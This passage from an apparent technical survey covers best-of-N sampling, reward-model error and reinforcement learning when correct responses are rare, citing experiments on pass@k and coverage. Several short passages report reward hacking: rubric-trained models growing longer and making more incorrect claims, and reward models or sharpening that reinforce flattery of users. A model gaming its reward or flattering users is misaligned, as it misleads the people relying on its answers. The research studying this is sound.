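Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N by measuring success and error differently. Their measure of success is win rate, the chance that the chosen response has a higher true reward than a new sample from the base model, with ties counting half. They measure the reward model's error by δ, roughly how often it ranks two responses from the base model in the wrong order.

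Developers usually train reward models on comparisons, which show which response is better but not by how much. Doubling every score changes a reward model's squared error but not which response best-of-N picks. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still have a large squared error, or have a small squared error and still misorder many responses of nearly equal quality.

Under these definitions, the loss of best-of-N is at most a constant times

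N × δ × log(1/δ) + E_M, with M = N/log(1/δ).

Sriraman and Block also prove that for any algorithm there is a problem on which the loss is at least of the order of the smallest value of M × δ + E_M over all M. Here E_M is the E_N-divergence with M in place of N, the part of the target's probability that increasing the base model's probabilities M-fold cannot supply. Apart from the logarithm, best-of-N with a well-chosen N therefore does as well as any algorithm can guarantee. But the guarantee is useful at large N only if the reward model is very accurate. If it misorders one pair in ten, N × δ reaches one at N = 10, and the bound is uninformative for larger N.

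The two papers are compatible because average reward and win rate can differ greatly. Suppose nearly all responses have true rewards between 0 and 1, but one in 10,000 has a reward of 100. A policy that always returns a response from the top 1%, but never one with a reward of 100, gets a reward of at most 1. Yet it wins at least 99% of its comparisons with the base model. The proofs that best-of-N is suboptimal rely on reward differences concentrated in such rare responses, which Sriraman and Block point out hardly affect the win rate. With pass/fail rewards, average reward and win rate are equivalent, and both papers find a tuned best-of-N close to optimal.

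Win rate is a sensible measure when people's comparisons are the only evidence of quality and no response matters much more than another, but it is a poor one when the size of a difference matters. For example, a policy could win 99 out of 100 comparisons by a small margin and give a dangerous answer in the other one.

Sriraman and Block agree that best-of-N goes wrong when N is too large, since the first term of their bound grows with N. Their remedy, which is simpler than rejection sampling, is to draw N responses and return a random one from the N/M with the highest scores. In the example with three kinds of response and M = 10, the top tenth consists of 99% good responses and 1% overrated ones, no matter how large N is. With M = 1,000, only the overrated responses remain. For a well-chosen M, the method matches the guarantee of best-of-N without getting worse at large N. They also construct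 problems on which the chi-squared method loses more win rate than theirs by an arbitrarily large factor.

### Rare good behaviour without a verifier

All of these remedies need good responses to outnumber bad ones with similar scores. In the lemma example, ten invalid proofs pass for every valid one and all get the same score, so no selection rule based on the score can pick a valid proof more than about 9% of the time. The scorer has to improve, which is also difficult when good responses are rare.

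Developers typically train a reward model on judgements of the base model's own responses. If good responses have probability 1 in 10,000 and people judge 1,000 responses, there is a 90% chance that none of them is good. A low average error is then weak evidence that the reward model can recognise good responses. A reward model that scores every response zero has a mean squared error of only 0.0001, because it is wrong only about the good ones. With C = 10,000 and ε² = 0.0001, √(C × ε²) is 1, which is all of the available reward. Similarly, if a model flatters its users 9,999 times in 10,000, nearly every comparison people make will be between two flattering answers. A reward model trained on those comparisons may learn which flattery people prefer without learning whether they would prefer candour.

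*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much reward-model errors at different quality levels matter when a developer optimises the KL-regularised objective. The calculations assume that the reward model gives the right overall distribution of scores but may assign them to the wrong responses. The optimised policy gives responses exponentially more weight as their scores rise. With β = 0.1 and scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, a response at the 99th percentile gets about 134 times the weight of one at the median. In their calculations, a reward model that ranked only the top 10% correctly came close to the best possible win rate at a moderate distance from the base model. When the errors were at the top instead, the win rate collapsed as the policy moved further from the base model.

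The base model almost never produces the examples a reward model needs most. Developers can take them from a stronger model, but a reward model trained on those may learn to recognise the stronger model's style. Zhang and colleagues instead had GPT-4.1 write a weighted list of criteria, or rubric, for each prompt and refine it by identifying what distinguished pairs of very good responses. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base against these rubrics and compared the results with Qwen3-8B, a fully trained version of the same model. On health questions, the win rate was 21.7% with rubrics written from the prompt alone and 34.4% with rubrics refined on diverse, very good responses. GPT-4.1 also judged the comparisons, so part of the gain may reflect agreement with its own preferences.

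Rubrics can give too little weight to what a response should leave out. In the collections that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined, 90.2% of the weight rewarded a response for containing something and only 8.6% for leaving something out. Training raised the share of "contain" criteria that responses met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "leave out" criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses also grew longer and made more incorrect claims. This is a particular problem for honesty and harmlessness, which depend heavily on what a response leaves out.

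## Reinforcement learning when good responses are almost never sampled

When good responses are very rare, reinforcement learning can fail even with a perfect verifier, because nearly every batch contains only bad responses.

### Groups in which every response fails

GRPO gets no training signal from a group of 16 failures. For the lemma, where p is one in 10,000, only about 0.16% of groups contain a valid proof. In a group with one valid proof, the proof gets a weight of 3.9 and each failure a weight of −0.26, so a single success can have a large effect. But the developer has to sample about 10,000 responses, on average, to get one.

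The table assumes that each training step uses 48 groups of 16 responses and that p is the same for every prompt.

| p | Groups with at least one success | Average steps per success |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 15% | 0.13 |
| 10⁻³ | 1.6% | 1.3 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.16% | 13 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0016% | 1,300 |

The true gradient is small but not zero. REINFORCE raises p, the probability of a good response, and the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p. When p is 10⁻⁴, the gradient of p is therefore ten thousand times smaller than that of log p. An estimate from 16 responses is then almost always exactly zero and occasionally large. Giving hard prompts more weight does not help when every sampled response fails. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method that weights prompts this way, but notes that a prompt with no correct sampled response contributes no gradient under this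 method, REINFORCE or GRPO.

Prompts for which a base model almost never samples a good response are common in real training sets. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the base model failed all eight attempts on 823 of 5,584 MATH training problems. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) report in *POPE* that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer than half the problems in a larger mathematics collection within 32 attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each, though some of those attempts may have run out of tokens. Many training recipes discard problems on which every response fails, which saves computation but also removes any chance of learning from a rare success.

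### Draws and rewards as separate costs

A better algorithm might explore more efficiently than GRPO. To find out how much this could help, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separately count the reward queries an algorithm makes, which they call data, and the responses it samples from a model, which they use as a measure of compute. The distinction matters when a person or a slow program has to judge each response.

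The analysis covers a simple class of models in which each response has d numerical features. Each policy is the base model's distribution tilted by a weighted sum of these features, which takes the place of the reward. Training changes only the weights in that sum, so the setup resembles a language model in which only the last layer can change.

The key assumption concerns access. The algorithm can discover a response and its features only by drawing it, either from the base model or from any other policy in the class. It cannot write a response directly or ask for the one with the highest predicted reward. Foster and colleagues call this access a sampling oracle, and prove that in the worst case the number of draws must be at least of the order of

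min{C_max, exp(R_max/β)}.

C_max is the largest factor by which the target policy raises any response's probability, R_max is the range of the reward, and β sets the penalty on divergence from the base model. The second term appears because tilting cannot raise a probability by a factor of more than exp(R_max/β). For the lemma, C_max is about 10,000 at β = 0.05. It is only 146 at β = 0.2, because only 1.5% of that target policy's responses are valid proofs.

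In the precise theorem, with R_max = 1, the second term is exp(1/(2β)) and d must be at least about 1/β³. The theorem does not apply to algorithms that query the rewards of at least an eighth of all possible responses, which is infeasible for long texts.

In the proof, the algorithm must find one valuable response that the base model rarely produces. It can draw from the base model until this response appears, which takes about C_max draws. Or it can try policies with other weights, but only those whose weights point almost exactly in the right direction produce the response often, and finding such a direction by trial and error takes exponentially many draws in d. So drawing from updated models, as reinforcement learning does, is not enough to avoid the bound, because the algorithm also needs information about which update to make.

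Learning can require far fewer reward evaluations than samples from the base model. If the reward is a weighted sum of 100 known features, the rewards of about 100 suitably varied responses determine all the weights, and hence the reward of every other response. The XPO algorithm uses this kind of structure by adding an exploration bonus to its training objective. It needs at most on the order of d²/ε² reward evaluations, where ε is the permitted loss, regardless of how well the base model covers the target. But nobody has shown how to carry out XPO's optimisation efficiently, even for this simple class.

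The saving depends on getting information from mediocre responses. A proof checker gives zero to every invalid proof, so 1,000 failures may say little about where to find a valid one. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, analyse pass/fail rewards when each prompt has a single correct response. If the base model gives that response probability α, a version of policy gradient needs on the order of

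(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

rewards, apart from logarithms, to bring the error down to ε. Here γ measures how clearly the model's features separate correct tokens from incorrect ones. They also show that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. With this kind of reward, a rare good response is therefore expensive in both draws and rewards.

### SpannerSampling

Foster and colleagues designed an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few rewards and keeps the number of draws within a polynomial of the lower bound. It first draws many pairs of responses from the base model. It obtains a pair's rewards only if the difference between the two responses' features is poorly represented in the pairs it has already kept. These informative pairs form the "spanner". Similar pairs add almost nothing to it, so the number of rewards stays limited however many responses the algorithm draws.

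The algorithm then estimates the reward weights from its data and tilts the base model's distribution towards responses with high predicted rewards. It sets the prediction to zero wherever the spanner provides too little evidence. Without this step, an estimation error could produce an exploratory policy so far from the base model that rejection sampling would take too many draws. The algorithm draws a response from the restricted policy, obtains its reward, updates the estimate and repeats.

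Apart from logarithms, the number of rewards is at most on the order of d² × R_max² / (β × min{ε, β}), which does not contain C_max. The number of draws is at most C_max × R_max²/β² times the square of the number of rewards. Saving rewards would be valuable if an expert took an hour to judge each response and a draw took a second, but about 10,000 draws would still be needed when p is one in 10,000. The final policy also generates responses by rejection sampling from the base model, so each new response takes on the order of C_max draws.

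Foster and colleagues also proved that, if the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, algorithms that explore only with policies from the original class cannot be efficient in both rewards and running time. This suggested that ordinary training could not match SpannerSampling. The hypothesis is that even algorithms using random choices need exponential time for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem. Anthropic (2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, refuted it, so the proof no longer establishes the theorem's conclusion, although the conclusion may still be true. The refutation offers no practical shortcut so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that a similar algorithm from OpenAI amounts to exhaustive search for any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The lower bound on draws still stands because it did not use the hypothesis.

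### Exploring one token at a time

An algorithm that can return to a partial response and redraw the next token may need far fewer draws. Foster and colleagues call this multi-turn exploration. The relevant ratio is then

C_cond = the largest value of target(next token | text so far) / base(next token | text so far).

Suppose a response consists of 100 two-way choices. The base model makes each choice correctly half the time, and the target always chooses correctly. C_cond is then 2, while the ratio for whole responses is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

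The multi-turn version of SpannerSampling works backwards from the last token. It learns which final tokens are worth choosing after a varied collection of partial responses, uses the result to evaluate the tokens before them, and repeats this until it reaches the first token. Because it needs to cover only the next choice at each position, the number of draws is polynomial in C_cond instead of C_max. A step can also be longer than a token, such as a lemma within a proof.

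This improvement requires the strong assumption that the target policy chooses each token using a weighted sum of known features, which implies that a similar sum gives the value of a partial response. If the target is instead a password of 100 binary digits, and only the complete password earns a reward, the ratios are the same as in the previous example. But each wrong guess rules out only one possibility, so finding the password takes on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ guesses. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a set of features that met its assumption for every possible password would need an enormous number of features or enormous weights.

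If each digit were checked as it was entered, 100 checks would be enough to find the password. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove a general version of this for models whose features separate correct tokens from incorrect ones. For prompts that the base model almost never answers correctly, the amount of training needed can grow exponentially with the length of the response if the reward comes only at the end, but grows in proportion to the length if a correct reward follows each token. In their simulations, when a prompt's correct response had a probability near zero, that probability stayed near zero with final rewards but rose with token-by-token rewards.

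### When the model judges itself

Coverage also limits training in which a model improves by scoring its own responses. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this "sharpening" because it concentrates probability on responses that the model already scores highly. In the version they analyse, a response's score is its log-probability under the base model. The aim is for the new model to give the base model's most likely response with probability above one half, at which point choosing the most likely token at each step is certain to produce that response.

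They define the coverage coefficient C as the average, over prompts, of 1/base(most likely response). They prove that, for some classes of models, any algorithm that only draws responses and reads their probabilities needs at least on the order of

C × log(size of the model class) / [ε² × (1 + log(C/ε))]

draws to sharpen the model on all but a share ε of prompts. Best-of-N followed by fine-tuning on the selected responses comes close to this limit, with N on the order of C/ε for each prompt.

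The bound assumes the same number of draws for every prompt, although a few prompts can dominate C. If the most likely response has a probability of one half on 99% of prompts and one in a million on the other 1%, C is about 10,000, and that 1% accounts for almost all of it. Varying the number of draws by prompt reduces the dependence on accuracy from 1/ε² to 1/ε. Huang and colleagues also show that deliberate exploration can replace C with a measure of the model class's structure, which may be much smaller.

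Sharpening gives the model no new evidence about the world. It helped in the experiments because more likely responses to mathematics problems tended to be correct more often. But if flattery is the most likely response, sharpening makes the model flatter its users more.

### Experiments from near-zero success

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested the effect of p by changing it directly. They first fine-tuned some copies of each model to produce a particular film quotation more often. They then trained the models with a reward for producing the quotation and no credit for near misses.

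| Model | Probability before reinforcement learning | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, fine-tuned | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 14.04% | 98.7% |

The fine-tuned rows are the most informative because they compare copies of the same model, but they do not establish a threshold for other tasks. On a problem from the AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 3.9% and reached only 10.2%.

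Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested three of the methods meant to help when successes are rare, along with a variant of GRPO, on a graph search task. Each graph had ten branches of ten nodes from a central node, and the model had to give the path to a specified endpoint. The base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never succeeded during training. A model that picked a branch at random and followed it correctly to its end would have succeeded one time in ten, so this model must have struggled to follow branches as well as to choose among them.

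All four methods ended with a success rate of zero. They all worked on graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the base model began at about 20%, so the implementations were not simply broken. The failures had different causes:

- VinePPO gives credit to individual steps. It completes a partial response several times before and after each step, and rewards the step if the success rate rises. When every completion fails, the change is zero and the step gets no credit.
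- Progress Rewards estimates the same kind of change with a different model. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two helper models that solved 65% and 85% of the large graphs. These gave non-zero credit to about half of the steps or more, but the model under training often ended up repeating characters. The researchers suspect that the helpers were too unlike it.
- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning rewards a model for having at least one success among N attempts, which should encourage variety. With failure almost certain, its formula gave failed responses very large negative weights, and training became unstable. A stronger KL penalty stabilised it, but the success rate stayed at zero.

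Adding easier graphs to the training data worked without changing the training algorithm. When half of the examples had five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve the large graphs too. A model trained only on these easier graphs solved about 65% of the large ones. At that rate, more than 99% of groups of five responses contain at least one success, so ordinary reinforcement learning has enough successes to learn from.

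### When easier problems transfer

The choice of easier problems matters. Prakash and Buvanesh also tried graphs with two branches of five nodes and graphs with five branches of two nodes. The model learned each easy task but never solved the large graphs. On the two-branch graphs, it learned to try two branches and then answer, and on the graphs with short branches, it could look up the answer without backtracking. A mixture of all the sizes worked, which is useful when a developer does not know in advance which examples will help.

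These results are compatible with the lower bound of Foster and colleagues. Their worst case has a single prompt, with no other data to show which change of weights would make the hidden response likely. Easier graphs provide that information because the same procedure solves graphs of every size, so training on them raises p for the difficult prompt before the model has solved it.

Competition problems in mathematics have less in common. Qu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 very hard problems mixed with 256 that it solved about 30% of the time. The model improved faster at first, but eventually solved fewer of the hard problems than when it trained on those alone. Using easier problems, which it solved about 60% of the time, made the result worse. The researchers attribute this to "ray interference", in which training keeps improving responses that already earn rewards and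 so slows the discovery of new ones. Rewarding the model for choosing tokens more randomly, or optimising pass@k directly, did not help either.

Qu and colleagues had more success when they gave the model the opening of a human-written solution. Suppose a model finds the right opening once in 1,000 attempts and then completes the solution one time in ten. Its probability of success, p, is one in 10,000. Supplying the opening raises p to one in ten, so 81% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. They trained the model on the problems both with and without openings. The share of hard problems solved at least once in eight attempts was about 13% higher than with any mixture of easy and hard problems. The model did not need the opening in later attempts, so part of what it learned carried over to the original problems.

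Changing a problem's format can also raise p. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) took problems that a model had failed 64 times and rewrote them in more constrained formats. Accuracy rose, and after fine-tuning on correct responses, the improvement carried over to the original versions. Building the easier version requires a known answer, just as openings require a known solution, so neither method can be used for a lemma that nobody has proved.

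### Partial credit

Partial credit can show that some failures are closer to success than others. Clay and colleagues repeated their AIME experiment with a judge that gave credit for five milestones in the known solution. The success rate rose from 3.9% to 92.2%, compared with 10.2% when only the final answer counted. But a copy of the model that they had trained to avoid the correct answer stayed at 0% even with partial credit, although its average reward rose to about 0.6 as it learned to reach some of the milestones.

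In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used partial credit on puzzles they had designed. They borrowed the mechanics from an old computer game and invented a programming language for the solutions. In one family of puzzles, a program had to accept coloured tapes that contained a given sequence and reject all others. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. These 12,800 failures are consistent with an average p of up to about 0.02%, so p may not have been zero. Still, ordinary GRPO made no progress when only fully correct programs earned a reward.

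The researchers then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This reward stopped improving after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct. Incorrect programs can still earn partial credit. For example, a program that accepts every tape passes every test whose correct answer is "accept". But training on partial credit had moved the model to a better starting point. The researchers took a checkpoint from this warm-up phase and continued training with rewards only for fully correct programs. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, or roughly 350,000 responses, and then rose quickly to nearly 100%.

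Sun and colleagues call the rise "grokking" and describe it as the moment when the model discovers the key strategy. Gradual learning can produce a similar curve. Suppose one parameter controls p through a logistic curve, and REINFORCE follows the exact gradient. When p is small, the gradient and the effect of a given parameter change on p are both proportional to p, so p grows at a rate proportional to p². If p starts at 10⁻⁴, 99% of the time it takes to reach 50% passes before it reaches 1%. An early plateau is therefore poor evidence that training has failed, and the shape of the curve is not enough to tell whether the model discovered something suddenly or steadily reinforced a rare success.

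Reusing earlier successes made the rise come sooner but slowed the learning that followed. Training on other puzzles could also replace the warm-up if they were closely related. Practice in recognising patterns led to near-complete mastery, but practice on an about equally difficult task, treating the colours as binary numbers, did not. On a harder family of puzzles, even giving partial credit failed. The share of tests passed rose slightly and then levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program.

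Partial credit avoids the lower bound by supplying information that is missing in the bound's worst case, but someone has to provide that information. In programming, test cases provide it with little effort, while Clay and colleagues needed the solution to build their milestones. A judge without the answer is more widely applicable but less reliable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* used one to grade the steps of mathematical solutions. When training covered the full set of MATH problems, the judge's grades worked as well as the answer key. They worked less well than the key on the 1,758 problems where the base model got at most three of eight attempts right. The answer key still provided a useful signal on this subset because 935 of the problems had at least one correct attempt.

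## Whether reinforcement learning extends what the base model can reach

Reinforcement learning can greatly raise the share of problems that a model solves on its first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether training lets the model solve problems that the base model couldn't, or only makes it reliable on problems that the base model already solved occasionally. The usual test compares pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, before and after training, with k in the hundreds or thousands. If the base model matches the trained model at large k, it could already produce correct responses, but only rarely.

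### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen2.5 base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, against versions trained with GRPO on school and competition mathematics. They drew up to 1,024 responses per problem on six mathematics benchmarks. The trained models did better with one response per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model led by about nine percentage points with 128 responses per problem. Tests on programming and visual reasoning showed the same pattern.

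The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, other problems | pass@256, other problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

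The loss at k = 256 is small compared with the gain at k = 1, and most of the loss came late in training. Five other algorithms ended within about two points of the base model's 69.1%, three of them slightly above it.

Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. The researchers also read the base model's reasoning on the 25 GSM8K questions it solved least often and found at least one valid solution for 24, so lucky guesses do not explain its successes.

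They also measured the base model's perplexity, the inverse of its geometric average probability per token, on the trained model's responses to two AIME problems. Perplexity was about as low as it was for the base model's more typical responses. This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because over 1,000 tokens a 1% difference in perplexity changes the probability of a response by a factor of about 21,000.

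Later experiments have reproduced the main result. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identifies 29 GSM8K questions that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. When given up to 64 samples per question, the model solved all 29 even before training. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

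### Longer training

Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2025 with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). Their method includes a penalty on KL divergence from a reference model, and it periodically resets that model so that training can continue for much longer. They reported that the trained model found solutions the base model did not reach even with extensive sampling, mainly on tasks where the base model was weak.

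Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had worked on ProRL, tested this on a larger scale in *The Invisible Leash?*. They gave the ProRL models and their starting model between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each of 3,404 questions, with the same number of attempts for the models they compared. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Both models solved 2,388.

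The results behind these totals differ widely between tasks. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first ProRL model solved 96% of the questions on the first attempt and the starting model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On BoxNet, where the model must plan how to move coloured boxes to their targets, the ProRL model stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested. On a task about counting animals' legs, the ProRL model solved 28% on the first attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the ProRL model reached only 30% and the starting model 40%. The starting model had already been trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, so it may have had less left to discover through reinforcement learning.

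Ordinary training can also produce both gains and losses. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks problems that a model failed in all 256 attempts before training. After training, the model could solve some of them, but it no longer solved a larger number of other problems. When the researchers restricted updates to problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks. This fits the idea that the losses come from continued practice on problems the model already solves.

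### Unfamiliar puzzles and tools

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, suspected that the focus on mathematics and code had shaped the debate, because base models see so much of both in pre-training. They built GURU, a set of 92,000 problems in six domains, and trained the 7B and 32B Qwen2.5 base models on it. On AIME 2024, the trained 7B model lost its lead over its base model at k = 64, much as Yue and colleagues would predict, but the trained 32B model kept its lead at every k tested.

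On zebra puzzles, where a solver works out from clues who lives in which house, both trained models solved puzzles that their base models did not solve. Training on these puzzles was essential. GURU-7B scored 39% on them, while comparable models trained mainly on mathematics or science scored 1% or less.

Sampling settings account for part of the apparent narrowing. Training makes a model's choices less random, so the same temperature gives less varied responses. Cheng, Hao and colleagues improved their trained models' pass@k at large k by raising the temperature or relaxing top-p. Yue and colleagues had earlier raised the trained model's temperature until its responses were as random as the base model's, but the base model still had the higher pass@k at large k.

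Reinforcement learning might extend what an agent with tools can reach, because the agent can use one search result to choose its next search. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, measured pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T searches. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions and tested it with k = 64. Each attempt allowed up to five searches, except in mathematics, where the model had no search tool.

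| 100 questions of each kind | Base model solves | Trained model solves | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

One question of the last kind is what nationality a film's director has. On these questions the base model scored slightly higher at k = 1, 36.3% to 33.5%, but the trained model overtook it as k grew. The usual pattern in mathematics is the reverse.

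Zhai and colleagues conclude that training made it possible to solve questions that the base model could not solve with any number of samples. Their data don't support so strong a conclusion, because after 64 failures the base model's chance of success on a question could still be as high as 4.6%. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five gains to one loss would occur 22% of the time. Pooling both kinds of search question gives ten gains and two losses, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time, so some improvement is likely. Zhai and colleagues attribute it to a shift in probability among strategies the base model already had. Neither model gained much from more than two searches, and training mostly improved how the model used what it found.

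### Gains and losses from the same training

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both patterns in a single model. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps, then drew 1,024 responses per test question.

| Benchmark | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@1,024 before | pass@1,024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
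| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 36.7% | 46.0% | 100% | 97.5% |
| CodeContests | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

The first-attempt score rose on every benchmark, while the score at 1,024 attempts fell on three and rose on three. GPQA is multiple choice, so its scores at 1,024 attempts mean little.

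The changes in AIME coverage depend on very few correct responses. Coverage of AIME 2024 fell from 27 problems to 25 because the trained model never solved two combinatorics problems that the base model had solved. In 1,024 attempts at each, the base model had solved the first three times and the second once. If the trained model had the same success rates, it would still have a 5% chance of never solving the first problem and a 37% chance of never solving the second. On AIME 2025, the trained model solved two problems that the base model never solved, one 24 times and the other once. Cheng, Huang and colleagues report that neither change in coverage is statistically significant (p = 0.5 for each).

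Other changes are far too large to be due to chance. After Gemma-3-12B-IT was trained on the same mathematics problems, its successes on one BoxNet question rose from 0 to 749 out of 1,024 attempts. It solved more BoxNet questions overall, raising its coverage from 16% to 30%, but its pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3% because it became less reliable on questions it could already solve.

Losses can be just as large. When the researchers added 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training, its pass@1 on CodeContests rose to 31.6%, but on one question about summing differences between numbers, its successes fell from 375 in 1,024 attempts to none. The base model had sometimes sorted the numbers first, which is fast, whereas every program the trained model wrote ran out of time.

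### How a change of strategy can widen or narrow coverage

Cheng, Huang and colleagues had a language model classify the strategies in 16 responses from each Qwen model to each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after the mathematics training. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's programs compared positions pair by pair, while 11 of the trained model's used binary search. Sixteen responses are too few to show that a strategy is new, since one that the base model uses 17% of the time still has about a 5% chance of appearing in none of them.

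The researchers explain these shifts with a model in which a response has two stages. The language model first picks a strategy z from a fixed library, then writes an answer y:

P(z, y | prompt) = P(z | prompt) × P(y | prompt, z).

Training makes valid strategies more probable on the training prompts. The change carries over to a new prompt x′ according to its overlap cᵢ with each training prompt xᵢ, measured on the model's internal features:

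trained(z | x′) ∝ base(z | x′) × product over i of [trained(z | xᵢ) / base(z | xᵢ)]^cᵢ.

If training runs to convergence with a vanishingly small KL penalty, only the strategies with the most support from overlapping training prompts survive on the new prompt. Call this set S, and let M be the strategies that are valid for the new prompt. The survivors keep their proportions from the base model, so the chance of picking a valid one becomes

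base(S ∩ M) / base(S).

Reinforcement learning can change how often a model succeeds without teaching it a new strategy. Suppose the base model tries algebra on 99% of its attempts at a question, exhaustive search on 0.99% and a symmetry argument on 0.01%, and only the symmetry argument works. If training removes algebra and keeps the other two in the same proportion, the chance of using symmetry rises from 0.01% to 1%, and pass@1,024, the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts succeeds, rises from about 10% to nearly 100%. If training removes symmetry instead, both chances fall to zero.

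Cheng, Huang and colleagues then prove when such shifts must change the coverage of a whole benchmark. They assume that a valid strategy always leads to a correct answer. For a share α of the questions and N samples, with N above ln(4/α):

- Coverage shrinks by more than α/2 if training removes every valid strategy on at least a share α of the questions, and the base model's p is at or below ln(4/α)/N on at most α/4 of them.
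- Coverage grows by more than α/4 if the base model's p is at most 1/(4N) on at least a share α of the questions, and the trained model's p is at or below ln(4/α)/N on at most α/4 of them.

With α = 10% and N = 1,024, the two thresholds for p are 0.36% and 0.024%. The proof mainly uses the formula for repeated failures. When p is above ln(4/α)/N, all N attempts fail with probability below α/4. For the better model, p may be lower on α/4 of the questions, so it misses fewer than α/2 of them. In the first case, the trained model misses at least α of the questions. In the second, the base model solves each of its hard questions with probability at most N × 1/(4N), or one quarter, so it misses at least 3α/4 of all questions.

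These conditions are sufficient but hard to meet. In the example with α = 10%, one of the two models must solve over 95% of the benchmark, whereas the trained Qwen model solved only about half of BoxNet. The theorem shows that reweighting can raise or lower coverage, but it does not explain the size of the measured changes. It also assumes a fixed library of strategies, so it cannot rule out that training sometimes creates new ones.

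A controlled experiment supports the idea that reinforcement learning selects among strategies. *Select and Improve* (2026) applied it to models that had already learned to solve problems by reasoning forwards, backwards or either way. Models with only one strategy stopped improving at about 50% to 60% accuracy on harder problems. The model with both strategies did better because it could learn which one to use.

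In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) argue that training did more than select among solutions the base model already produced. After training on simplifying Boolean circuits, Qwen3-4B found within 16 attempts short valid solutions that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before training. It also applied the shortcuts it had learned to a type of circuit that the training never required. They argue that the base model has the necessary components in weak form, and that training combines them into a reliable procedure.

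### Facts the training did not contain

Factual questions offer a cleaner test, because a model cannot work out an obscure date by reasoning. Yang, Zang and colleagues (*Beyond Reasoning*, 2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer such questions directly, with no written reasoning. They removed any test question that concerned the same fact as a training question, so any improvement on the test must have come largely from recalling facts the model had learned before this training.

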